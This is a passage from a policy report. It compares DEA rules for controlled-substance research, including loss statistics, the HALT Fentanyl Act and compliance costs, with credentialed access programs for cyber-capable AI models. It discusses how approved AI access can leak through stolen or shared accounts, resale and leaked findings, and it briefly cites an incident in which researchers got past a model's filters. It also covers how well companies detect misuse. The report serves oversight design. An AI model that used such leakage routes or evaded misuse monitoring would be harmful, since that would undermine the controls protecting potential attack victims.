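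The problem looks even smaller when measured by quantity. Pharmacies reported losing 7.8 million opioid units (such as tablets), while suppliers sold about 16 billion units to pharmacies, hospitals and other retail holders in the same period, so roughly one unit was lost for every 2,000 sold.

For an AI program, the most useful figure is the number of confirmed diversion events in a year divided by the number of user-years, meaning the total time for which approved users held access. If 500 users have access all year and another 500 have it for six months, the program has 750 user-years. Three confirmed events would then give a rate of 4 per 1,000 user-years. The company also needs some rules for counting:

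- An event is one course of misuse by one person or group. Otherwise, a thief who sends 500 requests through a stolen account would count as 500 cases.
- The population includes users whom the company later removed. Otherwise, the company could improve its rate by expelling offenders and leaving them out.
- Events belong to the date of the misuse. If a theft in March comes to light in October, the company has to revise its figure for March.

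### What registrants have to report

Registrants must notify the DEA within one business day of discovering a theft or significant loss. They must then file a full electronic report within 45 days, under the rule published in DEA's *Reporting Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2023). The agency had proposed 15 days for the full report, but most commenters thought this was too short for a proper investigation. Some also wanted to abolish the one-day notice as redundant, but the DEA kept it so that it could act immediately, before anyone had worked out what happened.

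The deadlines run from discovery, which the DEA has never defined, though it acknowledges that people often discover a loss in stages. It also declined to define "significant loss", because a loss that is routine for a manufacturer could be alarming in a small clinic. The University of Minnesota's *When to Use Form 106 to Report a Theft or Loss* suggests that researchers consider the quantity, any pattern of losses, whether the drug is a likely target for diversion, and whether particular people had access each time. Researchers record minor discrepancies in their own files and don't report them unless they suspect theft.

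This keeps weighing errors out of the national figures, but it could also let a patient thief take a little at a time. The guidance is meant to prevent this by treating any continuing pattern of small losses as significant. That depends on someone noticing the pattern, and in a small laboratory the thief may be the only person placed to notice it.

The reports miss thefts that nobody notices. *Controlled Substance Waste*, a review of how health care facilities handle leftover drugs, notes that diversion in hospitals can go undetected for long periods and that nobody knows its true extent. The reports also include many accidental losses, so they can't be used as either a lower or an upper limit on diversion.

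Accidents make up a large share of reported losses. Of the pharmacy reports for 2023 and 2024, 49% were for losses in transit, 25% for packaging discrepancies and only 18% for known or suspected employee theft. In hospitals, employee theft made up 57% of reports. DEA's *Pharmacy Burglary and Armed Robbery Theft Reports of Controlled Substances* warns that a reported theft or loss "does not necessarily equate to illicit use". Registrants also don't have to tell the DEA if they get the drugs back.

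### How often researchers report a loss

Dividing the reports by the number of registrations gives a rough comparison between types of holder:

| Type of holder | Registrations, March 2024 | Reports, 2023 and 2024 | Reports per 1,000 registrations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | 68,911 | 36,756 | 267 |
| Hospitals and clinics | 19,749 | 6,807 | 172 |
| Analytical laboratories | 1,535 | 12 | 3.9 |
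| Researchers, all schedules | 9,424 | 29 | 1.5 |
| Doctors and similar practitioners | 1,424,034 | 1,288 | 0.5 |

Researchers filed reports at a similar rate in an earlier period. DEA's *Supply Chain Conference 2024* (2024) lists 83 reports from researchers from 2019 to 2023. Miller's *Research and the DEA Registration* (2019) gives 8,829 researcher registrations in February 2019. Averaging that number with the 2024 figure yields a rate of about 1.8 reports per 1,000 registrations a year. Both periods include 2023, so they don't independently confirm each other.

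Researchers report far fewer losses than pharmacies, but a pharmacy handles controlled drugs all day and takes frequent deliveries, while a laboratory may open its safe once a week. Doctors report losses at an even lower rate than researchers, probably because many only write prescriptions and keep no stock. A fair comparison would divide losses by the number of times somebody handled a drug, a figure the DEA doesn't publish.

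The DEA doesn't split the researcher reports by schedule, so these figures don't give a rate for Schedule I researchers. That rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 29 reports came from the 847 Schedule I registrations, to 17 per 1,000 a year, if all of them did. The figures therefore don't show whether the stricter review for Schedule I leads to fewer losses than the lighter review for other schedules, which is the comparison an AI company would most like to see. The DEA also doesn't give the causes of the losses researchers reported, so the combined figure of 1.5 measures reported losses rather than diversion.

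The 83 reports covered only 289 units in total, or about 3.5 each, compared with 486 per pharmacy report. But these totals may leave out powders, which researchers often buy and which DEA instructions say to report in milligrams. A few milligrams of a fentanyl variant could also be more dangerous than a bottle of tablets.

### Errors and changes in the data

Pharmacies account for a much smaller share of theft and loss reports than they did in the early 2000s. From 2000 to 2003, registrants in 22 eastern states with 53% of the US population reported 12,894 incidents, and pharmacies accounted for 89.3% of them, according to research quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Theft of Pharmaceuticals*. The researchers described almost 28 million dosage units as "diverted", although the data included losses as well as thefts. In 2023 and 2024, pharmacies accounted for 56% of reports nationwide. Another 28%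 came from reverse distributors, companies that take back unwanted drugs and usually destroy them.

Part of this change seems to reflect a change in reporting. In Texas, reports from reverse distributors rose from 22 in 2018 to 3,913 in 2021, according to the Data Liberation Project's *DLP Dispatch #8* (2023). The project had asked the DEA for its theft and loss reports since 2010, but the agency sent only totals by state, type of holder, cause and year. Without the individual reports, outsiders can't easily tell whether Texas had a wave of thefts or a few companies began reporting every miscounted box, though the second seems much more likely.

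The totals also include at least one figure that can't be right. Nebraska pharmacies are recorded as losing 6,586,240,471 units to burglars in the first nine months of 2022, which is more than all the hydrocodone and oxycodone that suppliers sold to retail holders in the whole country that year. The DEA's later total for burglaries nationwide from 2019 to 2023 is 21 million units, so the agency must have corrected or removed the Nebraska entry. A single typing error can badly distort a total measured in units but would barely affect a count of reports.

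The reported causes of loss are unreliable too. MuckRock's *Crunching the DEA's drug loss data* showed that "other" was by far the most common cause in data for early 2013. The DEA has since dropped "other" and "unknown" from the form. When the pharmacy chain CVS and a distributors' association asked for them back, the agency refused, saying they would produce vague information. A pharmacist who doesn't know where the tablets went must now choose a specific cause, so the newer figures may look more precise than they are.

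Counts of reports have a different weakness, because they can rise much faster than the quantity lost. *Opioid losses in terms of dosage and cost* (Fan, Tscheng and colleagues) analyzed 64,964 Canadian reports of missing opioids. Pharmacies reported 4,587 incidents in 2012 and 22,517 in the first nine months of 2017, almost five times as many, but the quantity they lost rose only from 17.1 to 18.9 kilograms. Canada's health department had started inspecting pharmacies in 2015, and the researchers suspect that the inspections led pharmacies to report smaller losses more often.

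When detection improves, the number of reports goes up even if diversion is falling, so a company that judged its program by that number would have an incentive not to look for diversion. Fan and colleagues recommend measuring losses by dose, which works for opioids because milligrams of each drug can be converted into an equivalent amount of morphine. AI access has no such common unit, so a company would need to describe how serious each incident was and how hard it had looked for others.

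### Thefts from research laboratories

Individual cases show how research drugs are diverted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Oversight Is Lax in University Drug Studies* reports that a University of Minnesota pain researcher died in the spring of 1999 of an overdose of cocaine he had bought for his laboratory with federal grant money. He had bought at least 80 grams since 1996, although his grant proposals never mentioned the drug. His DEA registration allowed the purchases, and because cocaine is in Schedule II, he didn't have to give the DEA a research protocol that would have tied the cocaine to an experiment.

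Loss reports are least likely to reveal this kind of diversion. The supplier shipped the right amount to a registered customer, and the person responsible for reporting a theft was the one using the drug. Comparing his purchases with his research plans might have exposed him, but nobody was required to do so.

Other cases involved people who had no approval. A janitor at the same university stole heroin, cocaine and other drugs from a laboratory in 1991 and died of an overdose. In 1998, burglars stole almost $4,000 worth of the anesthetic ketamine there, and someone stole painkillers from an animal laboratory at the University of Montana.

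In the fiscal year before the article, the DEA had 2,413 diversion cases under investigation, 12 of which involved researchers. With about 4,500 registered researchers, that is 2.7 investigations per 1,000. Some of the researchers investigated may have been innocent, and other cases may have gone undetected because the agency rarely made surprise checks on laboratories. The closed cases ended in warning letters or administrative hearings. The article is 27 years old, and university policies have probably improved since a survey found that only 3 of 26 universities had written rules for research drugs. However, the article is the only one of these sources that counts suspected misuse by researchers separately from lost stock.

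### What a clean record proves

An AI company may have no confirmed cases to report, especially in a program's first year. That would be good news, but how good depends on how many users the program has. Suppose that each user independently has a probability *p* of diverting access during the year and that the company would detect every case. The probability of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

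(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/*n* for small *p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. If the 819 scientists approved for Schedule I research in 2020 had gone a year without a case, the bound would have been 3/819, or 0.37%. A true rate of one scientist in 300 would have been compatible with that record.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. An organization with Anthropic's Red Team Access can have up to 75 users, and a clean year for all of them rules out only rates above about 4%. To show that fewer than one user in 10,000 diverts access, a company would need 30,000 users with a clean year. Even a perfect record across the thousands of people OpenAI hopes to admit couldn't rule out a rate that might be too high for the most dangerous capabilities.

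Finding one case among 819 users, rather than none, raises the upper bound on the diversion rate from 0.37% to about 0.58%. A company that finds its first case therefore learns fairly little about its true rate, though it may learn a great deal about how its checks fail.

If a company would notice only a fraction *d* of cases, the bound weakens to 3/(*n* × *d*). With 819 users and a one-in-five chance of noticing each case, the bound is 1.8%, five times what it would be if the company noticed every case. A company that has no idea what *d* is can infer almost nothing from a clean record.

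Short periods have the same effect. A thousand users with three months of access each add up to only 250 user-years, which gives a bound of 1.2% a year. This will be a common problem because the programs change so often. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, so even its earliest customers have had it for about a month.

The assumption that users leak independently can also fail. If a thief breaks into a testing firm's network, dozens of approved accounts may leak at once, so a program with 1,000 users at 20 firms may behave more like one with 20 users. A cautious company would calculate the bound separately for users and organizations.

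### How AI access can leak

*Stolen and shared accounts.* Anyone who steals or borrows an approved user's login gets the same model as that user. A colleague who borrows one to save time may do nothing harmful, but the company never checked them. Drug law deals with a similar risk in electronic ordering, where a registrant signs orders with a private digital key. According to DEA, the holder must report the loss, theft or compromise of the key or its password within 24 hours of confirming it. AI companies should require the same for passwords, security keys and API keys, because a thief can use a stolen account immediately. They should also count account sharing separately from theft, since sharing is likely to be more common and less harmful.

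*Dishonest employees.* An approved tester may attack a company that never hired them, or help somebody else do so. The tester's employer may not know, or may prefer to keep quiet. Hospitals' reports suggest that insiders can be the main source of theft where many people handle a controlled item every day. The same may not be true of AI access, because an AI company can see the tester's requests and the tester knows it.

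An approved firm could resell access by offering a service that lets unchecked customers direct the model. The closest drug case is a distributor that sells to a rogue pharmacy. Resale can be hard to recognize because all the requests come from the firm's account, and a busy reseller may look like a busy testing team. When Anthropic and OpenAI approve such services, they should count a customer's misuse as diversion from the program, even if the firm followed its contract. Otherwise, a program could appear safe because misuse through its partners wasn't counted.

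Findings can leak before the flaw is fixed, even if only the approved user has access to the model. A tester might sell an exploit or lose a laptop with an unpublished report on it. These leaks are the hardest to count, because an attacker who uses the same flaw may have found it independently, possibly with another company's model. A reasonable rule is to count a leak as confirmed only if there is evidence that the finding left the approved user's control, and to list suspicious coincidences as suspected leaks.

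### Misuse that isn't diversion

Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved powerful AI models and break-ins, but not all of them are evidence against credentialed access.

- The Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 came before either company's program existed in its present form, so it is evidence about ordinary safeguards.
- The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's filters in June 2026 hadn't misused an approval, because the model was open to the public.
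- In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the capability did escape its intended limits, but through OpenAI's own testing and not through a customer.
- Illegal resellers supplied AI access for some of the recent attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen. This would be diversion if any of the resold accounts had special approval, but the typical attacker gained no new capability, which suggests that most did not.

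None of these incidents is a confirmed case of diversion by an approved user, but they don't show that the programs are secure either. An outsider who learned of a case couldn't calculate a diversion rate, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the number of approved users on its program pages.

A company's statistics should count incidents like the Hugging Face break-in separately. Staff and test systems often have access to models with fewer safeguards than any customer gets, so they can leak more dangerous capabilities. Statistics that covered only customers would leave out the group with the most access.

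### Figures a company could publish

A useful annual report would give the following for each access tier:

- the number of approved users and organizations, and the user-years they add up to
- confirmed diversion events, split into stolen accounts, shared accounts, dishonest users, resale and leaked findings
- suspected events that the company is still investigating, and earlier ones that it has since confirmed or dismissed
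- the harm from each confirmed event, such as the number of organizations attacked and whether the attack succeeded
- the median and longest time from the start of misuse to its discovery, and from discovery to the removal of access
- who discovered each event: the company, the approved user, or an outsider such as a victim or the police
- the 95% upper bound on the rate, including when the count is zero

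Knowing who discovered each case is especially valuable because it helps to estimate how many cases the company missed. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 12 cases in a year, outsiders report 8, and 4 cases appear on both lists. The monitoring caught 4 of the 8 cases that outsiders reported, so it seems to catch about half of all cases. Its 12 cases therefore suggest a total of around 24. The two lists together contain 16, so the company has probably missed about 8.

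This estimate is probably too low, because clumsy attackers are more likely to appear on both lists, while careful ones may appear on neither. The company can get a second estimate by having trusted testers imitate misuse through approved accounts and recording how often its staff catch them. If the staff catch 15 out of 20, the company could use 75% as its detection rate when it calculates the upper bound. The tests should resemble careful misuse, or this rate will be too high.

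Some of these numbers could expose customers in a small tier. With only a dozen organizations in the highest tier, a detailed account of one incident might identify the victim. The company could publish a combined figure for small tiers and give the details to an outside auditor. It should still publish the total number of users and events, because both are needed to calculate a rate and they reveal very little about anyone.

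A company should also avoid setting staff a target for the number of confirmed cases, because the easiest way to meet it is to investigate less. A count can also change a lot without much change in the quantity lost, as in the Canadian pharmacy figures. Targets for the speed of discovery and the share of test cases caught are safer, because staff have to find misuse to meet them.

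## Compliance burden and ways to reduce it

Between February 2018 and January 2020, 28 scientists waited for permission to study fentanyl-related substances. GAO measured how long each stage took:

| Stage | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submission to complete application | 2 days | 0 days | 120 days |
| Complete application to referral to the FDA | 5 days | 0 days | 75 days |
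| Referral to FDA approval | 29 days | 8 days | 141 days |
| Complete application to the DEA's answer | 56 days | 19 days | 216 days |

The last row includes the two above it, plus the DEA's background checks and site visit, which seem to take about three weeks in a typical case, though medians of separate stages don't add up exactly. The DEA didn't give GAO the same detail for other Schedule I research, so these figures don't show whether a psilocybin researcher waits longer.

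The longest waits do more damage than one would expect from the median. If a scientist hires an assistant to start two months after her application is complete, she has a slightly better than even chance of having permission by then. In the worst case, she pays the assistant for five months before the work can begin. The DEA blamed the slow cases on missing information and competing work.

GAO counted the median FDA review as within the legal time limit, but the limit is 30 days for studies on people and 21 days for other research. Of the 27 approved projects still active in mid-2020, 13 were on detecting the drugs and 14 on making them or studying their effects. If none of the research involved human volunteers, as seems likely, the 21-day limit applied and the median review was about a week late.

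Scientists who wanted to change an existing registration waited longer than new applicants, even though the DEA had already checked them. With only 19 changes and 9 new registrations, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a good record made the process faster. A typical project needs several changes, so the same scientists face the wait repeatedly.

Incomplete paperwork is common but often causes little delay. In 2019, 70% of research applications arrived with something missing, but at least half of the 28 fentanyl applicants had a complete application within two days. One took 120 days, which the 56-day median excludes because it is measured from the date the application is complete. An AI company that measured its speed this way could report fast reviews even if applicants spent weeks answering its questions.

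### The approvals that come before the DEA

Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and some research organizations told GAO that getting every approval needed for Schedule I research can take more than a year. Ethics committees may meet infrequently, and the federal stage can't go ahead until the state and the institution have agreed.

If the whole process takes a year, the median federal stage of 56 days accounts for about 15% of the wait. Cutting that stage to 30 days would shorten the total wait by only 7%. For the scientist who waited 216 days, a 30-day review would have saved about six months. Faster federal review would therefore mainly help by preventing very long delays.

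Some researchers have proposed that the state, the institution and the federal agencies review an application at the same time. Federal reviewers would then sometimes waste time on plans that an ethics committee later rejects. How much time depends on how many applicants fail at the earlier stages, which GAO's figures don't show because they cover only people who had passed them. But saving other applicants months seems worth a few wasted reviews.

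### Why small institutions pay more

Much of the cost of registration doesn't depend on how much research a laboratory does. A scientist needs a locked cabinet, an inventory and somebody who understands the rules whether she has 5 milligrams of a drug or 5 grams. Large research universities have compliance offices that can spread this cost across many laboratories. Suppose a compliance officer costs $100,000 a year. A university with 50 registered laboratories pays $2,000 for each, while a college with one laboratory must pay the full amount or leave the work to the scientist.

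GAO did not estimate the cost of storage or staff, but it spoke to a researcher at a small institution who had no Schedule I registration because he couldn't manage the process without support. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with how the costs work.

Confusion about the rules adds to the burden. NIH officials said that some researchers didn't know whether several people could work under one scientist's registration, or whether an institution could hold a registration for all of them. DEA officials said both were allowed and admitted that the agency could explain its rules better. A university with a compliance office would probably have known this, but a scientist without one might have filed several unnecessary applications.

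### Notice in place of review

Under the ordinary procedure, a scientist can't start until the DEA approves, so any delay holds up her research. The HALT Fentanyl Act reverses this for some projects. The Congressional Research Service explains that the act's research provisions apply to Schedule I drugs in general, not just to fentanyl, so they also cover drugs such as LSD and psilocybin.

The text of the law, Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), sets out who can use the shorter route. The health, defense or veterans department must be carrying out the research or paying for at least part of it, or the drug must already have the FDA's permission for human testing. The scientist then sends the DEA a notice with four pieces of information:

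- the name of the drug
- the quantity she will use
- the number of the grant, project or FDA application that makes her eligible
- proof that her state allows the research

The researcher doesn't send a research protocol, because another part of the government has presumably read one. If she is already registered for Schedule I or II research, she may start 30 days after sending the notice. If not, the DEA must treat the notice as an application and, within 45 days, either register her or begin formal proceedings to refuse.

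The 30-day route is much stronger than the 45-day one. A registered scientist can start after 30 days even if the DEA ignores her notice. If the DEA ignores a newcomer's notice for 45 days, it has broken the law, but the act doesn't say that the newcomer is then registered. The newcomer is in much the same position as an applicant under the old time limits, who could complain about a late decision but couldn't use the drug.

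The act also makes it easier to get more of a drug. Under the ordinary rules, a scientist may buy an extra amount before the FDA approves it but can't use it until then. On the notice route, she sends a second notice that gives the extra quantity and states that the research hasn't gone beyond its original scope. The act doesn't require her to wait for an answer.

The pharmacologist's privately funded mouse study would qualify to skip the FDA's review if NIH paid for part of it, although the mice, the drug and the safe would be the same. NIH reviewers would have read her plan, but when a grant covers only a small part of a project, they may review only that part, so partial funding is a generous test.

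Grant reviewers can judge whether an experiment makes sense and whether the applicant can do it, but unlike the DEA, they aren't likely to ask who has a key to the drug cabinet. The act leaves the ordinary rules on storage and records in place, so it mostly removes a duplicate check on the science.

It is hard to tell whether these changes will increase diversion. DEA officials told GAO that they knew of no diversion from researchers approved to study fentanyl-related substances. But there were only 28 approvals, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%, even if the DEA would have noticed every case. Those researchers had also gone through the full review, so their record is not evidence that a lighter process is safe. It also gives no sign that the full review was stopping people who would have diverted drugs.

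### One registration for a whole laboratory

The DEA has historically required a separate research registration for each main place of work, even when the scientists were working on the same study, according to Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act Unpacking Its Significant Reforms for Controlled Substance Research* (2025). A university could need two registrations for one experiment if its chemists made a drug in one building and its biologists tested it in another.

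The act allows a single registration for several sites if the same institution controls them all and they are in the same city or county. Researchers must tell the DEA about each site before storing or using the drug there. This rule is broader than the one proposed by the federal working group that reviewed fentanyl policy, which would have covered only sites on one continuous campus. The rule doesn't help two universities that run a study together, or one university with laboratories in different counties.

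Colleagues can also share a registration. The registered scientist sends the DEA a colleague's name, job title and employer, and authorizes the colleague to work under her registration. The DEA then has 30 days to object. By law, she must accept responsibility for everything the colleague does with the drug. If the colleague steals some, the DEA can suspend or revoke the scientist's registration as if she had stolen it herself.

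This rule removes the need for a second application and gives the senior scientist who accepts responsibility for her colleagues a reason to supervise them. She knows much more about them than a DEA investigator could learn from a form, and she can see them every day. However, the rule may make her reluctant to take on someone she doesn't know well. It works best where the responsible scientist can watch what the others do.

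A smaller change reduces repeat inspections. A scientist who has passed an inspection and wants to add another drug in the same schedule, or in a less strict one, doesn't automatically need a second inspection, though the DEA can still visit if it sees a reason to. The exemption doesn't cover a move from a Schedule II drug to a Schedule I drug, so the pharmacologist might still get a visit if she studied fentanyl first and its variant later.

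Registered researchers may also process small amounts of a drug, for example by dissolving it or testing different dosage forms, without registering as manufacturers. They have to describe this work in their notice or protocol, or send the DEA a statement that it fits their approved research. The exemption doesn't let them grow marijuana.

### When a drug becomes illegal halfway through a study

Scientists sometimes face new legal requirements without having changed their work. In August 2026, the DEA used its emergency powers to put SR-17018, an opioid compound, in Schedule I. The compound came from publicly funded research into safer treatments for pain and opioid dependence, according to *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) by Students for Sensible Drug Policy, an advocacy group that had formally asked the agency not to go ahead.

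Ordinarily, a laboratory studying such a compound would have to stop work and apply, but the HALT Fentanyl Act lets some laboratories continue. A scientist who already holds a Schedule I research registration has 90 days to apply to add the new drug and may keep working while the DEA decides. She has to stop if the DEA begins proceedings to deny her application, but she can then get a hearing within 45 days. She can also show her supplier a copy of the application as proof that she may receive the drug. If the SR-17018 order took effect on the day the DEA published it, the deadline for that compound was November 25.

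The working group had wanted to cover scientists registered for Schedule I or Schedule II research, but Congress covered only those registered for Schedule I. A laboratory registered only for Schedule II that had studied SR-17018 alongside morphine, a Schedule II drug, would therefore have to stop its work on SR-17018, even though the DEA had already registered it to handle a dangerous opioid. The limit most hurts laboratories that had no reason to register for Schedule I until a drug they were already using was added to it.

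### Rules that the law required by January 2026

The act gave the Attorney General six months, until January 16, 2026, to issue rules implementing these changes. It allowed the rules to take effect immediately, with public comment afterward. As of July 2026, the Attorney General still hadn't issued any, according to SSDP's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026).

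The research rules still appear to be overdue, now by almost 11 months. DEA's list of new documents from July to December 4 includes many about adding drugs to Schedule I and a rule that renames narcotic treatment programs, but none of the titles refers to the act's research provisions. The closest is a November technical amendment to the regulation on changing an application.

The delay affects some provisions more than others. Read literally, the act lets a registered scientist start 30 days after sending her notice, even if no rules have been issued. But she would then be relying on an unanswered notice to possess a Schedule I drug. She would also have to persuade a supplier to sell it to her. The act specifies what proof suppliers should accept when a drug becomes controlled during a study, but not what they should accept under the notice route.

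Some members of SSDP tried to use the notice route with their Schedule II registrations and say they got no help. The group doesn't say how many tried, and it has an interest in showing that the system is failing, since it opposed the permanent scheduling of fentanyl-related substances. But its account is plausible because the rules are missing. The group's science policy chair also met several people at a psychedelic research conference in February who had never heard of the act.

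This experience suggests that a simpler procedure saves no time until applicants know how to use it. AI companies can avoid this problem fairly easily because they write both the rule and the form. Before a company announces a shorter route, it should add the route to the form and tell the people who answer applicants' questions about it.

### What it takes to join an AI program

Joining an AI program takes less time than registering for Schedule I research and involves mostly different work. An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access needs a paid plan, a physical ID and a phone that can take a live selfie. An organization also needs its legal name, address and registration number.

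The table compares the burden on scientists and on security teams. GAO measured how long real applicants waited, while Anthropic's times are targets.

| | Schedule I, ordinary route | Schedule I, notice route | CVP Defense Access | CVP Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Median 56 days, range 19 to 216 | Start after 30 days if registered; otherwise a 45-day limit | Two days | Two weeks, but running late |
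| Description of the work | Full research protocol | Drug, quantity and grant or FDA number | General description | General description and proof of an established team |
| More of the same work | Request to the DEA, then FDA approval before use | Second notice | No application | No application |
| New colleague | Notice and up to 30 days for the DEA to object | Same | Administrator adds the person | Administrator adds the person from the approved team, up to the limit |

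There is little evidence of how long AI applicants actually wait. AppSec Santa's author got approval in under three and a half hours in the spring, but that was one person under Anthropic's older, single-level program. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks, but not how much longer. A security firm that has promised a client a test next month would need to know the actual wait more than the target.

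A testing firm usually needs two approvals, one to join the program and one to use Claude for clients. Under Anthropic's target times, getting them one after the other takes about three weeks. A firm that uses Claude Mythos through a cloud provider can expect to wait about five more business days after it joins the program, and may have to complete another form and accept an offer from the provider. Anthropic could shorten the process by reviewing the firm and its client service together, as researchers have proposed for drug approvals.

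Several steps are easy to get wrong. An administrator has to submit the organization's application, preferably from a company email address, and can't edit it afterward. After approval, the administrator usually still has to assign the access to particular staff or workspaces before anyone can use it. In the developer console, the default workspace isn't eligible. None of these steps is difficult, but a small firm may go through them only once, with nobody who has done it before.

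Security conditions create most of the continuing work. A team that replaces ten API keys by hand every week, at five minutes each, spends about 43 hours a year on it. Software can do this automatically, but somebody has to set it up. Anthropic is phasing out these keys. In its developer console, workspaces with Red Team Access already have to turn API keys off, and those with Defense Access must do so on December 15. Anthropic recommends that programs prove their identity to get temporary credentials instead, which leaves no long-lived key to steal. The change should reduce both the risk and the weekly work, though every team has to do the work of switching.

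The device rules burden small firms most, as storage rules do in drug research. A bank already gives its testers company computers, controls their network traffic and checks their backgrounds, so Red Team Access may cost it almost nothing extra. A two-person firm may have to set up all of these controls. If they cost $10,000 a year regardless of team size, that is about $133 per person for a team of 75 and $5,000 per person for a team of two.

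Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This takes participants no time, but it may conflict with a tester's promise to keep a client's weaknesses confidential. An organization already exempt from data storage on the strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work. A firm without an exemption may have to renegotiate its contracts before it can use its access.

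OpenAI puts more of the burden on the user's account. Because it requires a physical security key, a sensible user buys two in case one gets lost. Its vague criteria for Daybreak Red may also take organizations more time to meet than a strict list would, because applicants don't know when to stop gathering documents.

### Which checks a company can borrow

The notice route is based on the idea that applicants shouldn't have to answer a question again if a competent reviewer has already answered it. Anthropic already does some of this by accepting testing accreditations, memberships and security certificates as evidence for Red Team Access. It also asks for links to sources it can check, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An applicant can supply a link to a source it can check in a minute, and the link is harder to fake than a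 description of the firm's skills.

A company should rely on another organization's review only for what that review checked. An accreditation body may know that a firm's testers are skilled, but not whether they protect their passwords. A business register shows that a firm exists, but not that anyone there can test a network. A firm can also still hold a certificate after the people who earned it have left, so the company should check the certificate's date and ask whether the team has changed.

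Anthropic could start by reviewing each firm once and then checking the settings on each of its accounts. This would be as safe as the current process and take less work. Anthropic now treats a customer's Claude account and developer console account as separate organizations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. A firm that uses both has to apply twice, although its legal name, accreditations and testers are the same. The security settings may differ between the accounts, but Anthropic's software can check many of them without a second application.

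OpenAI and Anthropic could also accept parts of each other's reviews, which would help the many testers who use both companies' models. But a criminal who fooled one company would then get into both programs. The companies could reduce this risk by sharing, with the applicant's consent, only facts that rarely call for judgment, such as a confirmed identity or business registration. Each company would still decide for itself whether the applicant should have a model that writes exploits.

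### Approving institutions without shutting out individuals

Approving an institution once is usually less work than approving each of its staff. The institution can employ someone who knows the rules, and it has a reputation and contracts to lose. Britain used this approach for some drug research long before AI companies adopted it. The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001 let the head of a research laboratory at a university or hospital handle Schedule 2 drugs without a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry, though Schedule 1 research still needed one.

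Britain, unlike the United States, puts heroin in Schedule 2 because doctors there can prescribe it. LSD and psilocybin went into Schedule 1. The 2001 rules therefore let a university laboratory study heroin under its general authority but required a Home Office licence to study psilocybin. As in the United States, the extra paperwork depended on whether the drug had a recognized medical use and had little to do with whether the laboratory could keep it safe.

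The exemption shows that a government can trust an institution and a role without vetting every project. It is a weaker model for the most dangerous AI capabilities, because a university can have thousands of staff and its good reputation is little evidence that any one of them is trustworthy. Anthropic's Red Team Access is a reasonable compromise because it approves the organization but limits access to a named team of up to 75 people.

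Institutional approval doesn't help people who don't belong to an institution. Independent researchers can apply only for the lower tiers at both companies, however good their work is. A rule modeled on the HALT Fentanyl Act's rule on colleagues could include them. A university, a software foundation or an established testing firm could sponsor a named researcher, supply the secure computer and network, and take responsibility for what the researcher does. The AI company would have 30 days or less to object.

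If one researcher's misuse automatically ended access for the whole sponsoring organization, few organizations would sponsor anyone they hadn't known for years. A better rule would end the sponsor's access only if it had failed to supervise the researcher or had hidden the misuse. Sponsors would then have a reason to report misuse quickly, which automatic punishment would discourage.

An AI company could also reduce the fixed cost by offering small security firms a ready-made workspace on its own servers, with the required sign-in, network limits and records built in. Testers would connect to it from their own computers. The workspace would handle compliance work for the firm, much as a compliance office does for a university laboratory. The AI company would have to pay for the workspace, but it could check the controls itself instead of relying on the firm's word.

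### When a change should need a new review

A change should need a new review only if it undermines a finding that the first approval relied on. If a scientist needs another 5 milligrams of a drug for the same mouse experiment, her identity, skill and purpose are the same, so the reviewer has to check only the quantity. If she wants to give the drug to people, most of the earlier findings no longer apply.

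The class-wide fentanyl protocol that DEA officials suggested to GAO follows the same principle, because the first review would cover variants that nobody had found yet. Security testing needs similar flexibility because a tester can't list flaws before finding them.

For an AI program, three levels of response would cover most changes:

- **No notice:** a new project for the same purpose, heavier use of the model, or a replacement computer that meets the same rules.
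- **Notice, with access continuing:** a new member of an approved team, a new team leader, or a new office under the same management.
- **A new review before access continues or expands:** a new owner, a first client service, or a move to a more powerful tier.

The middle level would work like the HALT Fentanyl Act's notices. The user tells the company what has changed and carries on unless the company objects. Delays in reviewing notices would then hurt the company rather than the user, which gives it a reason to keep up. However, access could continue for some days after a bad change before anyone reads the notice. That risk is acceptable when a new colleague joins a supervised team, but taking it would be reckless when a firm has just been sold to an unknown buyer.

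New applicants shouldn't get full access just because the deadline for a decision has passed, especially at the highest tiers. They can get partial access while they wait, as Anthropic's applicants do when they qualify for a lower tier. The DEA has no real equivalent, because it can't give a scientist a weaker version of the drug.

To tell whether any of these changes helps, a company should measure the time from an applicant's first submission to the first time the approved model does work that the ordinary one would have blocked. This includes the days spent correcting forms, waiting for a second approval and turning on access, which a target for decision time leaves out. The company should publish the median wait and the wait for the slowest tenth of applicants, separately for small and large organizations. It should also ask approved users how many hours they spent on the application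 and how many they spend each month managing keys, devices and records.

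## Chilling effects: research that is never begun

Chilling effects are hard to measure because licensing systems collect almost no data about people who decide not to apply. The approval rate is especially misleading. Suppose 100 scientists want to study a drug. Under light rules, all of them apply and the agency approves 95. Under heavy rules, only the 20 with the most support apply, and the agency approves them all. The approval rate rises from 95% to 100%, even though the number of approved projects falls by 79%.

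The value of a deterred project is also hard to estimate. A scientist who avoids a restricted drug usually studies something else, so the loss is the difference in value between the project she passed up and the one she chose. That difference may be large for patients who needed the first project, even if it matters little to her career.

### The researchers' case

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at Imperial College London, set out the best-known version of the complaint that drug controls deter research in a 2013 review with King and Nichols. *Illegal Drugs Laws* (Nutt, 2015) describes research that stopped when Britain banned whole groups of chemicals.

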